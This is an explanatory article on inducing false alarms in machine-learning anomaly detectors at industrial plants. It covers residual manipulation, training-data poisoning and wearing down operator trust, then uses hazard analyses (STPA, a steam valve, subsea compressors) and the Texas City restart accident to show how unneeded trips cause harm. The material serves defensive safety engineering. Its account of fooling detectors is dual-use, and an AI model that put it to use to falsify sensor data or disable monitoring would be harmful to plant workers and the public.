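# Attacks that use machine-learning detectors to cause false alarms and unneeded shutdowns

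## How a false alarm can stop a plant

An anomaly detector is software that learns how a system normally behaves and raises an alarm when the data do not fit that pattern. Water works, refineries, power stations and chemical plants can use one to catch failing equipment or an intruder. A false alarm, or false positive, reports a condition that does not exist. An induced false alarm is one that an attacker causes on purpose. It can hurt a plant that the attacker has not otherwise damaged, because an automatic system or a person may shut down equipment that was running well, or the staff may lose patience with the detector and start ignoring it.

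### The plant and its protections

A continuous process takes in raw material and turns out product without a break. It runs on control loops, described in NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on computers that run physical equipment. In each loop, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the operators want, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or breaker, carries out the command. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

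In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues describe a simple control loop in a room-sized water treatment plant that they used for experiments. When the sensor reports a pH above 7.05, the controller starts a pump that adds hydrochloric acid to the water. It stops the pump when the reading falls below 6.95. Operators monitor loops like this one on screens, change the set points and step in when something looks wrong.

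Plants whose processes can kill people usually add a separate safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. The system does this with a trip, a command that rapidly stops a process or piece of equipment. According to NIST, chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically have such systems, which are often fully independent of the normal controls, although some modern designs let the two communicate.

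An unneeded trip is called a nuisance trip. It disrupts more than restarting an office computer would, because operators often cannot stop and start a continuous process without affecting production, and they plan outages days or weeks ahead. It may also endanger people, since a stop command, like any other, can be unsafe in some circumstances. Hazard analysts call a command unsafe when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong duration leads to a hazard in a particular context.

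Engineers set the limits of a safety instrumented system in advance, based on what they know about which pressures and temperatures cause damage. A learned detector flags readings that differ from its record of normal operation. Many unusual readings are harmless, so an attacker only has to produce one of these to cause a false alarm.

An alarm's possible effects depend on where the detector sits. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of a plant. Some modern controllers run a small pre-trained model that looks for anomalies locally and helps keep the equipment in a known safe state. One level up, models analyze data from the supervisory system and alert operators to early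 signs of equipment trouble. In the business network, models search combined plant and office data for threats.

Plants do not yet commonly use AI-based detection. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners to find out why. The barriers included limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology.

### How the detector reaches an alarm

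*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) uses an example to explain detectors that monitor physical readings. If an operator opens an intake valve, the level in the tank should rise. If it does not, something is wrong with the controller, the valve or the sensor, and the cause may be a fault or an attack.

The detector first makes a prediction using a model of the plant, which may come from physical laws or past data. One of the simplest learned models predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of the last several readings, with weights chosen to minimize its errors on past data. Richer models also use the commands the controller has sent.

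Next the detector subtracts the prediction from the measured value to get the residual. For example, if a tank with a base of ten square metres receives 0.1 cubic metres of water a minute and releases none, its level should rise by one centimetre a minute. If the sensor reports a rise of four centimetres over a minute, the residual is three centimetres.

The last step compares the residual with a threshold. If the threshold is two centimetres, the tank reading raises an alarm. Some detectors judge each residual alone. Others keep a running total that grows when a residual exceeds a small allowance and shrinks when it does not, so several small deviations in a row can raise an alarm even if no single one would.

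An attacker can therefore change the measured value by falsifying the current reading, or change the prediction by falsifying earlier readings or commands. Poisoning, which means corrupting the detector's training data, also changes the prediction. The attacker could also disturb the process itself in an unusual but harmless way and let uncompromised sensors report it.

### Hiding an event, or raising an alarm without one

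In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) distinguished two goals an attacker might have. They used the example of software that monitors a computer network and classifies each event as "normal" or "intrusion". In an integrity attack, the software classifies an intrusion as normal. In an availability attack, the software makes so many errors, both misses and false alarms, that it becomes effectively unusable. They noted that an attacker might use this to force the administrator to disable the detector.

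Barreno and colleagues used "availability" to mean the availability of the detector. In a plant, one false alarm that trips a compressor leaves the detector usable but makes the plant unavailable. Some later work limits the term to attacks that aim at false positives. This definition fits plants better, but it still covers both making the detector unusable and stopping the plant, which are different harms.

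The same paper sorts attacks by access. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack uses probing or offline analysis to learn how the finished detector behaves, without changing its training. Detectors that keep learning while in service adapt better to changing conditions, but they also give an attacker an ongoing chance to influence what they learn. Barreno and colleagues warned that gradual attacks of this kind may be hard to spot.

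In an industrial plant, according to Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, an attacker can shrink the residual, which is the gap between predicted and actual states, to hide an attack, or enlarge it to cause a false alarm. They count an alarm as false if the plant's physical behaviour stayed normal. A detector that flags falsified readings has in a sense caught an attack, but an operator who reads the alarm as a report on the process will look for faults in equipment that is working normally.

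Jia and colleagues identify hidden attacks as the ones with serious consequences, and much of the research also focuses on them. Urbina and colleagues model an attacker who, by definition, never raises an alarm. They treat false alarms as something the defender must tolerate to have a sensitive detector.

Defenders have a reason to lower the alarm threshold, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep the residual below it. But each reduction makes it easier for an attacker who wants alarms to push the residual above the threshold. In their tank experiments, Urbina and colleagues found that a detector judging each reading alone could prevent a hidden overflow only at very small thresholds, which caused many false alarms.

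### Three routes to harm

A false alarm can stop a plant most directly when the response is automatic. In the general architecture in Urbina and colleagues' survey, the detector's output feeds a block that can change the controller's commands before they reach the actuators. If the plant has tied an alarm to a valve or a trip, one induced alarm is enough. The attacker must be able to alter data that the detector reads, and must know or guess which alarm triggers which action. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommends points at which a human must intervene.

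An attacker who can falsify sensor readings can sometimes stop the process by feeding the false values straight to the controller or the safety system, and then the detector adds little. But a detector may react to departures far smaller than those that would trip the safety system, so the attacker can change the readings by less. It may also read a copy of the data in a less protected part of the network, where an attacker can alter the copy without touching the control loop. Where in the network the attacker can alter data matters in practice. Jia and colleagues assume an insider who alters data between the sensors and the controllers, and remark that the network linking the controllers to one another is easier to manipulate.

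On the second route, a person makes the decision. NIST lists, among the incidents a plant may face, inaccurate information that causes operators "to initiate inappropriate actions". The attacker needs the same access to data as on the first route and must also convince the operator. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses, so the attacker may have to falsify those other readings too, or pick a condition that nobody can check quickly. Time pressure and the difficulty of diagnosing alarms both help the attacker. The practitioners whom Fung and colleagues interviewed often struggled with this diagnosis, which begins only after the detector has raised an alarm. An attacker with access to the settings does not need to falsify data. NIST also lists unauthorized changes to alarm thresholds that could shut down equipment.

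Repeated alarms do their damage more slowly, by leading people to ignore the detector, loosen its threshold or switch it off. Two entries in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describe versions of this. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* covers inputs that raise the number of detections so that analysts waste time reviewing them. *Erode AI Model Integrity* covers adversarial inputs that wear down confidence in a system over time, until the victim spends money trying to fix it and does the system's work by hand. Both entries define techniques and include no plant incidents.

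This third route is easier for the attacker in one respect, because no single alarm has to lead to a particular action or convince anyone for long. But the attacker must either keep access to the detector's inputs long enough to cause many alarms, or tamper with the training data once so that the detector misfires by itself. Apart from wasted labour, the harm comes later, when a real fault or a second attack occurs and the crew no longer responds to alarms. A loosened threshold also helps the attacker, because it lets a hidden attack push the process further before an alarm sounds.

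### Why most alarms may be false to begin with

The number of induced alarms needed to ruin a detector's credibility depends on what share of its alarms were real before the attack. For rare events, that share is surprisingly low.

Suppose a detector makes a decision once a minute and has a 0.01% chance of raising a false alarm in any minute without a real event. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, it will produce about 53 false alarms, or roughly one a week. If one real event occurs each year and the detector always catches it, about 1 in 54 alarms is real. That is a precision of 1.9%, so an operator who assumes an alarm is false will be right about 98% of the time.

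Now add 50 induced alarms spread over the year. The total rises to about 104 and the precision falls to 1.0%. For this detector the attacker has merely made a poor figure worse. Better detectors have more to lose:

| Chance of a false alarm per minute | Ordinary false alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Share after 50 induced alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 53 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% | 5.3 | 16% | 1.8% |
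| 0.0001% | 0.5 | 66% | 1.9% |

If a plant has one real event and 50 induced alarms in a year, at most 1 in 51 alarms is real, even if the detector makes no mistakes on its own. About one induced alarm a week cancels out the benefit of a hundredfold improvement in the detector's ordinary error rate, and an improvement that large would be hard to engineer.

The underlying argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which applied it to computer networks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the real event is. In Axelsson's hypothetical office network, with two intrusions and 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms were real. He believed staff would learn to ignore such a system even if they had time to investigate every alarm.

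That last step is a judgement about people and cannot be derived from the arithmetic. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in network security, so he relied on research into the control of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. That research seemed to indicate that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. They might pay attention for longer if the alarms came with good diagnostic information.

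The example also makes a generous assumption about its detector. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms, because a small percentage doesn't show how often the detector makes a decision. For one tank in their test plant, they found that a threshold giving a false alarm about every 170 minutes could prevent a hidden overflow, and they considered that rate tolerable. That is more than eight false alarms a day, or about 3,000 a year if the rate from their eight-hour run held. Fifty induced alarms would be hard to notice among so many. They also measured the interval with no attack under way, as is normal for such figures, so it doesn't indicate how often the alarm would sound if someone were trying to set it off.

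## An unneeded trip as an unsafe control action: a nuclear steam valve and a gas compressor

An induced alarm that trips a healthy plant reduces production, but whether engineers also treat it as a safety problem depends on how they look for hazards. Many methods start from broken parts, and here nothing has broken, since the detector responded to its data as designed and the equipment carried out the command. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead, so it can account for an unneeded stop command.

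### How STPA works

In their handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain why the method is needed by describing losses in which no component failed. Two of their examples are needless shutdowns. The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced touchdown signals, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device disabled cars being carried on ferries, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived.

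Analysts begin by listing losses. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, and the handbook's examples include death, pollution and loss of power generation. Analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a town is not, because the plant's engineers cannot control it. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the plant must not release radioactive material".

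The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of which people and machines command what and what information they get back. Each controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the process. An operator's process model is a mental one.

In the third step, analysts take each command and look for unsafe control actions, the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four types, which an aircraft's automatic brakes can illustrate:

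- **Not providing the command causes a hazard.** The brakes do not engage after landing.
- **Providing the command causes a hazard.** The brakes engage during a normal takeoff.
- **The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The brakes engage several seconds after they should.
- **The command stops too soon or lasts too long.** The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

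An unneeded trip belongs to the second type. The trip command is unsafe only in some contexts, and Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. Each entry must therefore name the context, which must be the true state of the process. For an induced alarm, the entry would be "the detector trips the reactor while the reactor is running normally". The falsified reading that triggered the trip belongs in the fourth step, which covers causes.

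To write loss scenarios, analysts work backwards from each unsafe command to explain why a controller might give it. The controller may have failed, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have sent it a bad instruction, or its feedback may be wrong or missing. Analysts also consider why a safe command might not take effect.

STPA is a worst-case method. A command stays on the list even if a backup would probably prevent the harm, because the backup might fail. The list therefore doesn't show how likely an accident is.

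### Closing a steam valve on an intact reactor

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) applies the method to the main steam isolation valve in a generalized version of the EPR, a pressurized water reactor. In such a reactor, radioactive coolant carries heat from the core to the tubes of a steam generator. Water on the other side of the tubes boils, and the steam drives a turbine, condenses and returns. The valve is on the pipe that carries the steam away from the steam generator. It stays open in normal operation because the flow of steam cools the reactor.

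The steam valve should be closed if a steam generator tube ruptures, or if the water supply pipe or the steam pipe leaks. Closing it contains the damage but cuts off the normal cooling route, so other systems must take over the cooling.

Thomas listed four hazards: a release of radioactive materials, a reactor temperature that is too high, equipment operating beyond its limits, and a reactor shutdown. Because shutdown is on the list, the analysis covers an unneeded valve closure even when nothing overheats or leaks.

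Whether to close the valve depends on four conditions, each with two values: the tube, the water pipe, the steam pipe and the adequacy of the other cooling systems. That makes 16 contexts. Thomas worked out the result of closing the valve in each one, and then the result of leaving it open. Grouped together, they come to this:

| Tubes and pipes | Other cooling | If the valve closes | If the valve stays open |
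|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Adequate | Reactor shutdown | No hazard |
| Intact | Inadequate | Reactor shutdown and excessive temperature | No hazard |
| Ruptured or leaking | Adequate | No hazard, if the timing is right | Excessive temperature and equipment damage; after a tube rupture, also a radioactive release and a longer shutdown |
| Ruptured or leaking | Inadequate | All four hazards | The same hazards as in the row above |

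Closing the valve is hazardous in nine of the 16 contexts, and leaving it open is hazardous in 14. These counts don't measure how often each context occurs, and a working reactor spends nearly all its time in the first row. An attacker who made the valve close on an ordinary day would shut the reactor down. Overheating it as well would require the other cooling systems to be inadequate at that moment, either by chance or because of a second attack.

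In seven contexts, leaving the valve open and closing it are both hazardous. Nuclear engineers and regulators whom Thomas consulted thought that earlier safety analyses might not have covered these contexts. Thomas provisionally assumed that the valve should stay open if only a tube had ruptured, accepting contamination in return for cooling, and should close if either pipe was leaking, but left both rules for specialists to review. In existing designs, by contrast, the valve's controllers ignore the other cooling systems and may close the valve automatically after any rupture. A convincing false report of a rupture would make such a controller close the valve even if the reactor had no other way to cool down.

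After a real tube rupture, the pressure in the steam generator should come down before the valve closes. If the valve closes too early, the pressure may rise, open a relief valve and damage equipment. An attacker could therefore also do harm during a real emergency by making a true alarm come too early.

Four controllers can order the closure: the operator, a non-safety control system, the automatic protection system and its backup. Their commands go to a priority module, which uses preset rules to choose the one to forward. The module has a sensor that measures torque on the valve to confirm that the valve has closed. The sensor does not measure pressure, temperature or steam flow, so the module cannot detect a needless command from its own readings.

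### Tripping a gas compressor on the sea floor

The steam valve analysis treats a shutdown as a hazard in its own right. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) did much the same with gas compressors, whose whole purpose is production. Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues explain that operators install these compressors on the sea floor to make up for falling pressure in old gas wells, as at the Åsgard field off Norway.

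*Application of STPA to Subsea Systems* (Kim and Lundteigen, 2018), a presentation of that work, lists four losses. A large gas release could kill or injure people on nearby vessels or platforms, or it could pollute the sea. Valuable equipment could be damaged, and production could fall or stop when the gas needed compression. Two of the resulting constraints conflict, because the unit "must stop compressing gas when gas leaks to the environment" but "must never stop compressing gas when gas compression is needed".

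The "trip compressor" command comes from a process shutdown system, which can act by itself or on an operator's order. The system's process model has three inputs: the operator's command, the state of other equipment on the sea floor, and the state of equipment on the surface. Each equipment state is either "normal" or "gas leak". The first constraint requires a trip during a leak, and without one the unit keeps feeding gas to the leak. A trip when there is no leak and the wells need compression interrupts production. The command passes through the motor's drive, whose process model contains only the commands it receives, so the drive, like the valve's priority module, cannot check whether a trip is needed.

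Across the whole system, Kim and Lundteigen found 129 unsafe control actions:

| Hazard | Unsafe control actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor damage | 66 | 51% |
| Low efficiency | 36 | 28% |
| Gas leak | 18 | 14% |
| Unnecessary production stop | 9 | 7% |

Nine is a small number, but it counts types of command and is a poor measure of risk, because one entry could stand for an event that happens monthly and another for one that never happens. *Utilization of risk priority number to systems-theoretic process analysis* (Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2020) sorts such lists by scoring how critical each entry is. In a subsea compression case, it set aside 38 of 130 unsafe control actions as significantly less critical. Such scores could decide whether a plant spends anything on preventing unneeded stops, which a team that scored only injuries would probably rank near the bottom.

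The same presentation covers an emergency shutdown system for subsea wells. An automatic controller can shut the wells by releasing the hydraulic pressure that holds their valves open. Failing to release the pressure is unsafe when one of the controller's preset emergency conditions has occurred. It is also unsafe to release the pressure when none has occurred, because the wells stop producing for no reason. Of the 30 unsafe control actions listed for this system, eight lead to an unneeded shutdown.

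Kim and Lundteigen traced these shutdowns to accidental causes. The controller may receive a wrong reading from a failed sensor, or its software may contain an error. An operator may order a shutdown because the controller passed on a wrong reading, or despite having correct information. But a controller that shuts the wells because a broken sensor reports gas would do the same if an attacker falsified the reading.

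### From false data to a command

STPA-Sec follows the same steps as STPA but includes malicious acts among the causes of unsafe commands. According to Khan and Madnick, in *Cybersafety*, Young and Leveson proposed it in a concept paper as a way to analyze safety and security together. Analysts concentrate on weaknesses in the plant's design, which its owner can change, and spend less effort on guessing who might attack. An insider and a foreign state may both be able to exploit the same unprotected sensor reading.

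Khan and Madnick applied their own refinement of the method to the electrical system of an industrial site with a 21-megawatt gas turbine generator. They describe a controller's process model as a potential target, because an attacker who corrupts it can make the controller issue a harmful command. Their main example is the automatic voltage regulator, which adjusts the generator's magnetic field to hold its voltage steady. If an attacker falsifies the voltage reading, the regulator, working as designed, corrects an error that does not exist and may ruin the generator within seconds.

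One of Khan and Madnick's scenarios begins with something close to an induced false alarm. The attacker injects feedback that convinces the operator that the regulator has malfunctioned. The operator has no independent reading to check and enables manual override, which the attacker then uses. Khan and Madnick attribute the operator's decision partly to management. If managers care most about keeping the plant running, an operator may try to solve the problem alone instead of calling an engineer. That pressure could also hinder an attacker who wants the plant stopped, because the operator would be reluctant to shut it down.

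The study also shows why plants keep adding automatic trips. The generator had no relay to protect it from excessive magnetic flux, which a regulator acting on false inputs could cause. Such a relay costs about $6,000 and the generator about $11 million, so the purchase is easy to justify. But the relay is also one more device that can disconnect a healthy generator if it receives false inputs. Khan and Madnick did not consider that risk because they were looking for ways to destroy the generator.

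Their companion study, *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020), treats lost output more directly. It examines the site's chillers, which supply cold water for air conditioning, and names two unacceptable losses: physical damage to critical equipment and "inability to provide chilled water". The chiller's controller monitors eight conditions, including the compressor motor's temperature and whether lubricating oil is available, and handles emergency shutdown. A false report of an overheated motor could therefore stop a healthy chiller and cause the second loss. The study concentrates on a different attack, in which someone changes the settings of the motor's drive to damage the compressor.

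### A learned detector that can trip a reactor

None of these plants had a learned anomaly detector, but analysts have used STPA on learned controllers. MIT's list of STPA work includes an analysis by Bowers and Thomas of an aircraft flown by a neural network. The following table is an illustration, not a published result, for a hypothetical chemical plant where a learned detector can trip a reactor. The losses it covers are injury, equipment damage and lost production.

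| Command | Process healthy | Process unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Trip given | Unsafe: production stops for no reason, and the stop may create a hazard of its own | Safe, if the trip comes in time |
| Trip withheld | Safe | Unsafe: injury or equipment damage may follow |

An attack can move a plant from one unsafe cell to the other, because a crew that has lost patience with false trips may remove the detector's ability to trip the plant. In a 2012 report with the same title as the later thesis, Thomas found a similar link in a fault tree for aircraft collision warnings. One box in the tree represented a controller believing that a warning was a false alarm. Thomas noted that engineers could not address this without asking why the controller believed it, and suggested that the system might have given too many false alarms before.

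In one possible loss scenario for the unneeded trip, an attacker gains access to the link between a temperature sensor and the detector. The reactor is at its normal temperature, but the attacker adds six degrees to each reading. The detector predicts the normal temperature, so the residual is six degrees. This exceeds the detector's threshold of five degrees, so the detector trips the reactor.

Reversing the unsafe control action gives the constraint "the detector must not trip the reactor while the process is healthy". The opposite cell gives another, "the detector must trip the reactor when the process is unsafe". Either constraint is easy to satisfy alone, by never tripping or always tripping, but satisfying both is hard. Engineers could raise the threshold to ten degrees, but the attacker could then add eleven, and the detector would no longer respond to a real rise of eight. If the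 attacker can reproduce all the readings of a real emergency, no threshold will help, because the detector receives the same data in both cases and must give the same command.

The way out is information that the attacker cannot falsify so easily. A plant might require agreement between separate sensors before it trips, and Kim and Lundteigen recommend redundant sensors, for example an arrangement that needs two out of three. They proposed it against sensor faults, but the same logic determines how many readings an attacker must control:

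| Readings required for a trip | Readings to falsify for a false trip | Readings to falsify to hide a real event |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |

Requiring two sensors to agree before a trip makes a false trip harder to cause, but it also lets an attacker hide a real event by falsifying only one of them. Adding a third sensor and tripping when any two agree removes that trade-off, provided the attacker has to reach each sensor separately. If all three readings travel over one network link, falsifying two takes little more effort than falsifying one. A learned detector may also lose the benefit of voting. It can combine many readings into one prediction, so one altered value may be enough to enlarge the residual.

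If the constraints still conflict, someone has to choose between them. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank their losses, and most would rank injury above lost production. The detector would then trip the plant in doubtful cases, which is what an attacker who wants a shutdown needs. A plant could instead use the detector only to raise alarms and leave trips to a safety instrumented system with fixed limits and separate sensors. The plant would then lose the detector's early response and would still depend on the operator's judgement.

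### Is an unneeded trip only an economic matter?

Engineers who design trip systems have usually put safety first in the same way. Much of their work follows two international standards, IEC 61508 on electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 on those in process plants. Under both, a dangerous failure is one that can prevent a needed trip. A failure that causes an unneeded trip generally counts as a safe failure, because it takes the process to the state the designers chose as safe.

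Counting unneeded trips as safe failures can improve a device's rating. IEC 61508 uses the safe failure fraction, which is the rate of safe failures plus the rate of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, divided by the total rate of safe and dangerous failures. Suppose that in a billion hours a device has 60 safe failures, 30 detected dangerous ones and 10 undetected dangerous ones. Its safe failure fraction is 90 out of 100, or 90%. If a worse design adds 100 failures that cause unneeded trips, the fraction rises to 190 out of 200, or 95%, although the device doesn't protect people any better. Under one of the standard's design routes, a higher fraction can allow engineers to use less redundancy.

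IEC 61511 requires designers to specify how often a safety function may trip unnecessarily. They normally estimate that rate from random equipment failures, but an attacker can choose when and how often to cause a trip. The estimate also leaves out trips caused by falsified data, because the device that responds to the data has not failed.

There is a good case for treating unneeded trips as a purely economic problem. A stopped plant usually harms nobody, and a crew that worries about lost production may hesitate to trip the plant when it should. The published analyses give this view some support. In the most ordinary context Thomas considers, closing the valve unnecessarily leads only to a shutdown. Kim and Lundteigen link an unneeded compressor stop only to lost production, not to injury.

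Proponents of STPA usually reply that stakeholders may name lost production as a loss, which makes an unneeded trip unsafe by definition. Leveson and Thomas say they use "unsafe" in this broad sense. In an example about train doors, Thomas marks one case in which the doors stay shut as not hazardous, but notes that it would be hazardous if the analysis counted inconvenience to passengers. This reply justifies listing the unneeded trip as an unsafe control action and assigning someone to prevent it, but it does not show that anyone is in danger. A plant owner who already knew that shutdowns cost money learns little from the label.

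A better reply is that the stop itself may be dangerous, apart from the physical strain of stopping and restarting a plant. In Thomas's second row, the pipes are intact and the reactor is healthy, but the other cooling systems are inadequate, so closing the valve makes the reactor too hot. A designer who classes every unneeded closure as a "safe failure" would miss this, because they would be assuming that the state after the command is safe whatever else is happening in the plant. STPA requires the analyst to check each context separately, so it can add to the standards without replacing them. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, who took part in an evaluation of STPA judged it "a suitable complement to existing regulatory activities".

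## How an unneeded shutdown can become a safety loss: Texas City and other continuous plants

A plant that has stopped producing may still hold hazardous substances, and someone will eventually have to restart it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre made both points about factories idled by Covid-19 in *Pandemic measures and chemical process safety*. Engineers who class an unneeded trip as a safe failure assume that a stopped plant is safe, which is often but not always true.

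In October 2002, a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after its owner, First Chemical, shut it down. The US Chemical Safety Board found that about 4,500 litres of a raw material for dyes had remained in the column. Steam leaked through the valves and heated the liquid until it decomposed, although staff thought the column was isolated. The explosion injured three workers.

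### The Texas City explosion

Restarting a plant can be more dangerous than leaving it idle. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), workers were restarting part of a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol, after shutting it down a month earlier for planned maintenance. The shutdown was not a nuisance trip and no attacker was involved, so the accident is evidence of the danger of restarting, but not of how often false alarms stop plants.

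They were restarting a 52-metre tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Its level gauge covered only a short span within the bottom 2.7 metres. During the night, the crew filled the tower until the gauge read 99%, past two high-level alarms set at about 72% and 78%. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but the second, a separate backup, never sounded.

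In the morning, after a poor handover, the day operator resumed the feed but kept the outlet valve closed, believing the instructions were not to send the heavy product to storage. For more than three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and none flowed out. By 1:04 p.m. the level was 48 metres, but the gauge showed 2.4 metres and falling. The operator thought the fall was normal for a tower that was heating up.

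Ten minutes later, the liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down to three relief valves. The added pressure opened them, and about 196,000 litres flowed towards a drum whose stack was open to the air and had no flare to burn what came out. Liquid shot from the top of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum.

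Several of these conditions came from the long maintenance period and would not normally follow a trip. The trailers were there for maintenance work on neighbouring units. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably tired. Supervisors had postponed repairs to the faulty level gauge until after the start-up because the schedule was too tight.

Other conditions at Texas City could easily arise after a trip. The control screen did not clearly show that far more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it. The one supervisor with experience of the unit left for a family emergency, and nobody took over. The written procedure covered a single continuous start-up, but the night crew had stopped partway through, and the day crew did not know exactly which steps were complete. A false trip halfway through a start-up could leave a crew with the same uncertainty.

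The crew's wish to avoid a trip also played a part. The procedure called for a gauge reading of 50%, but operators told the CSB that the level usually dropped during a start-up. If it dropped too far, liquid would stop flowing from the tower to the furnace, and the furnace would trip and end the start-up, so they kept the level well above 50%. That trip would have been genuine, because it protected the furnace tubes from overheating. But a crew that has been through many false trips has the same reason to run equipment in ways that avoid another.

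Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), points out that few of the causes at Texas City were random equipment failures. Her list includes poor maintenance, inadequate procedures, a badly designed control board and managers who tolerated serious departures from safe practice. The CSB examined 19 start-ups of the tower over the previous five years and found that most had departed from the written procedure and that high liquid levels were common. Because such weaknesses persist from one start-up to the next, every unneeded trip adds a start-up in which they could cause an accident.

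### What the accident statistics count

The CSB cites two estimates of how much more likely incidents are during start-ups. In 1996 Amoco, which then owned the Texas City refinery, analyzed 15 years of its own operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than during normal operation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body, estimated that they were five times more likely. It relied on a 1992 insurance survey of large property losses, so its estimate reflects expensive accidents, which are not always the ones that hurt people.

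The CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) reports that, of 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998, three happened while workers were starting up continuous equipment. Those three were only 8% of the incidents, but they killed 22 people and injured more than 170. Texas City presumably accounts for 15 of the deaths, so the death toll depends heavily on one accident.

*Tame Your Transient Operations* (*Chemical Processing*, 2010), by the ExxonMobil engineers Ostrowski and Keim, reports that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, yet more than half of process safety incidents occur then. If the shares were exactly 10% and 50%, incidents would be nine times as frequent per hour in transient operations as in normal operation.

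But the figure relies on a very broad definition of transient operations, which covers runaway reactions, emergency actions and releases of dangerous material as well as start-ups and planned shutdowns. A plant in the middle of an accident therefore counts as being in transient operation, which makes the figure partly circular. The underlying data also date from 1998 or earlier.

Insurers' data show a similar pattern. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) cites a 2016 analysis of major losses at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites. Failures in how people operated the plant were the main cause of 57% of the losses, and 63% of those happened during transient operations. These made up about 36% of all the losses, and far more of them began during start-up than during any other transient operation. Clarke's own review covers man-made losses above $50 million, so it may miss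 accidents that injured many people but did little damage.

*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026), the newest count, is less alarming. It classifies 81 incidents that companies reported to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) between 2020 and January 2025, but it leaves out those the CSB investigated in full, which probably removes some of the worst.

| Phase of operation | Incidents | Share |
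|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 41 | 51% |
| Shut down for maintenance | 25 | 31% |
| Start-up, shutdown or temporary operation | 15 | 19% |

Half of these incidents happened in normal operation, but plants spend most of their time in that phase. If plants spend a tenth of their time in the last group of phases, that group's 19% share of incidents is nearly twice its share of the time. The middle row also suggests that a stopped plant is not necessarily safe, although much of the danger there comes from maintenance work, which a brief trip may not involve.

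None of these counts separates restarts after a nuisance trip from other restarts. Shutdowns forced by outside events may be a closer comparison. In a 2021 presentation for the Joint Research Centre, Wood listed four fatal accidents linked to shutdowns and start-ups that followed Covid-19 lockdowns or market changes: two in India, one in Italy and one in South Africa. But many of those plants would have had some warning and stood idle far longer than a plant would after a trip.

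### From a stopped process to an injured person

Many of the best examples of how a sudden stop can hurt people involve power cuts. The Joint Research Centre's *Learning from incidents involving power supply failures* (2021) covers 90 chemical incidents, which killed 21 people. A power cut is usually harsher than a trip, because it can stop the cooling pumps and disable the gas detectors at once, while engineers design a trip to leave such equipment running. The study also includes only power cuts that contributed to an incident, so we can't tell from it how often a sudden stop ends harmlessly.

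Rapid cooling can break hot equipment. Operators of a steam-cracking furnace, which breaks up hydrocarbons at 500 to 1,100°C, normally cool it to 200°C at 50°C an hour, which takes about 13 hours. At a petrochemical site in 2018, a power failure cut off the steam supply and the furnace stopped abruptly. The tubes carrying the hydrocarbons broke and fell to the bottom of the furnace, where the hydrocarbons apparently caught fire. This damage came from a single severe shock, but repeated trips can also damage metal gradually because it expands and contracts each time.

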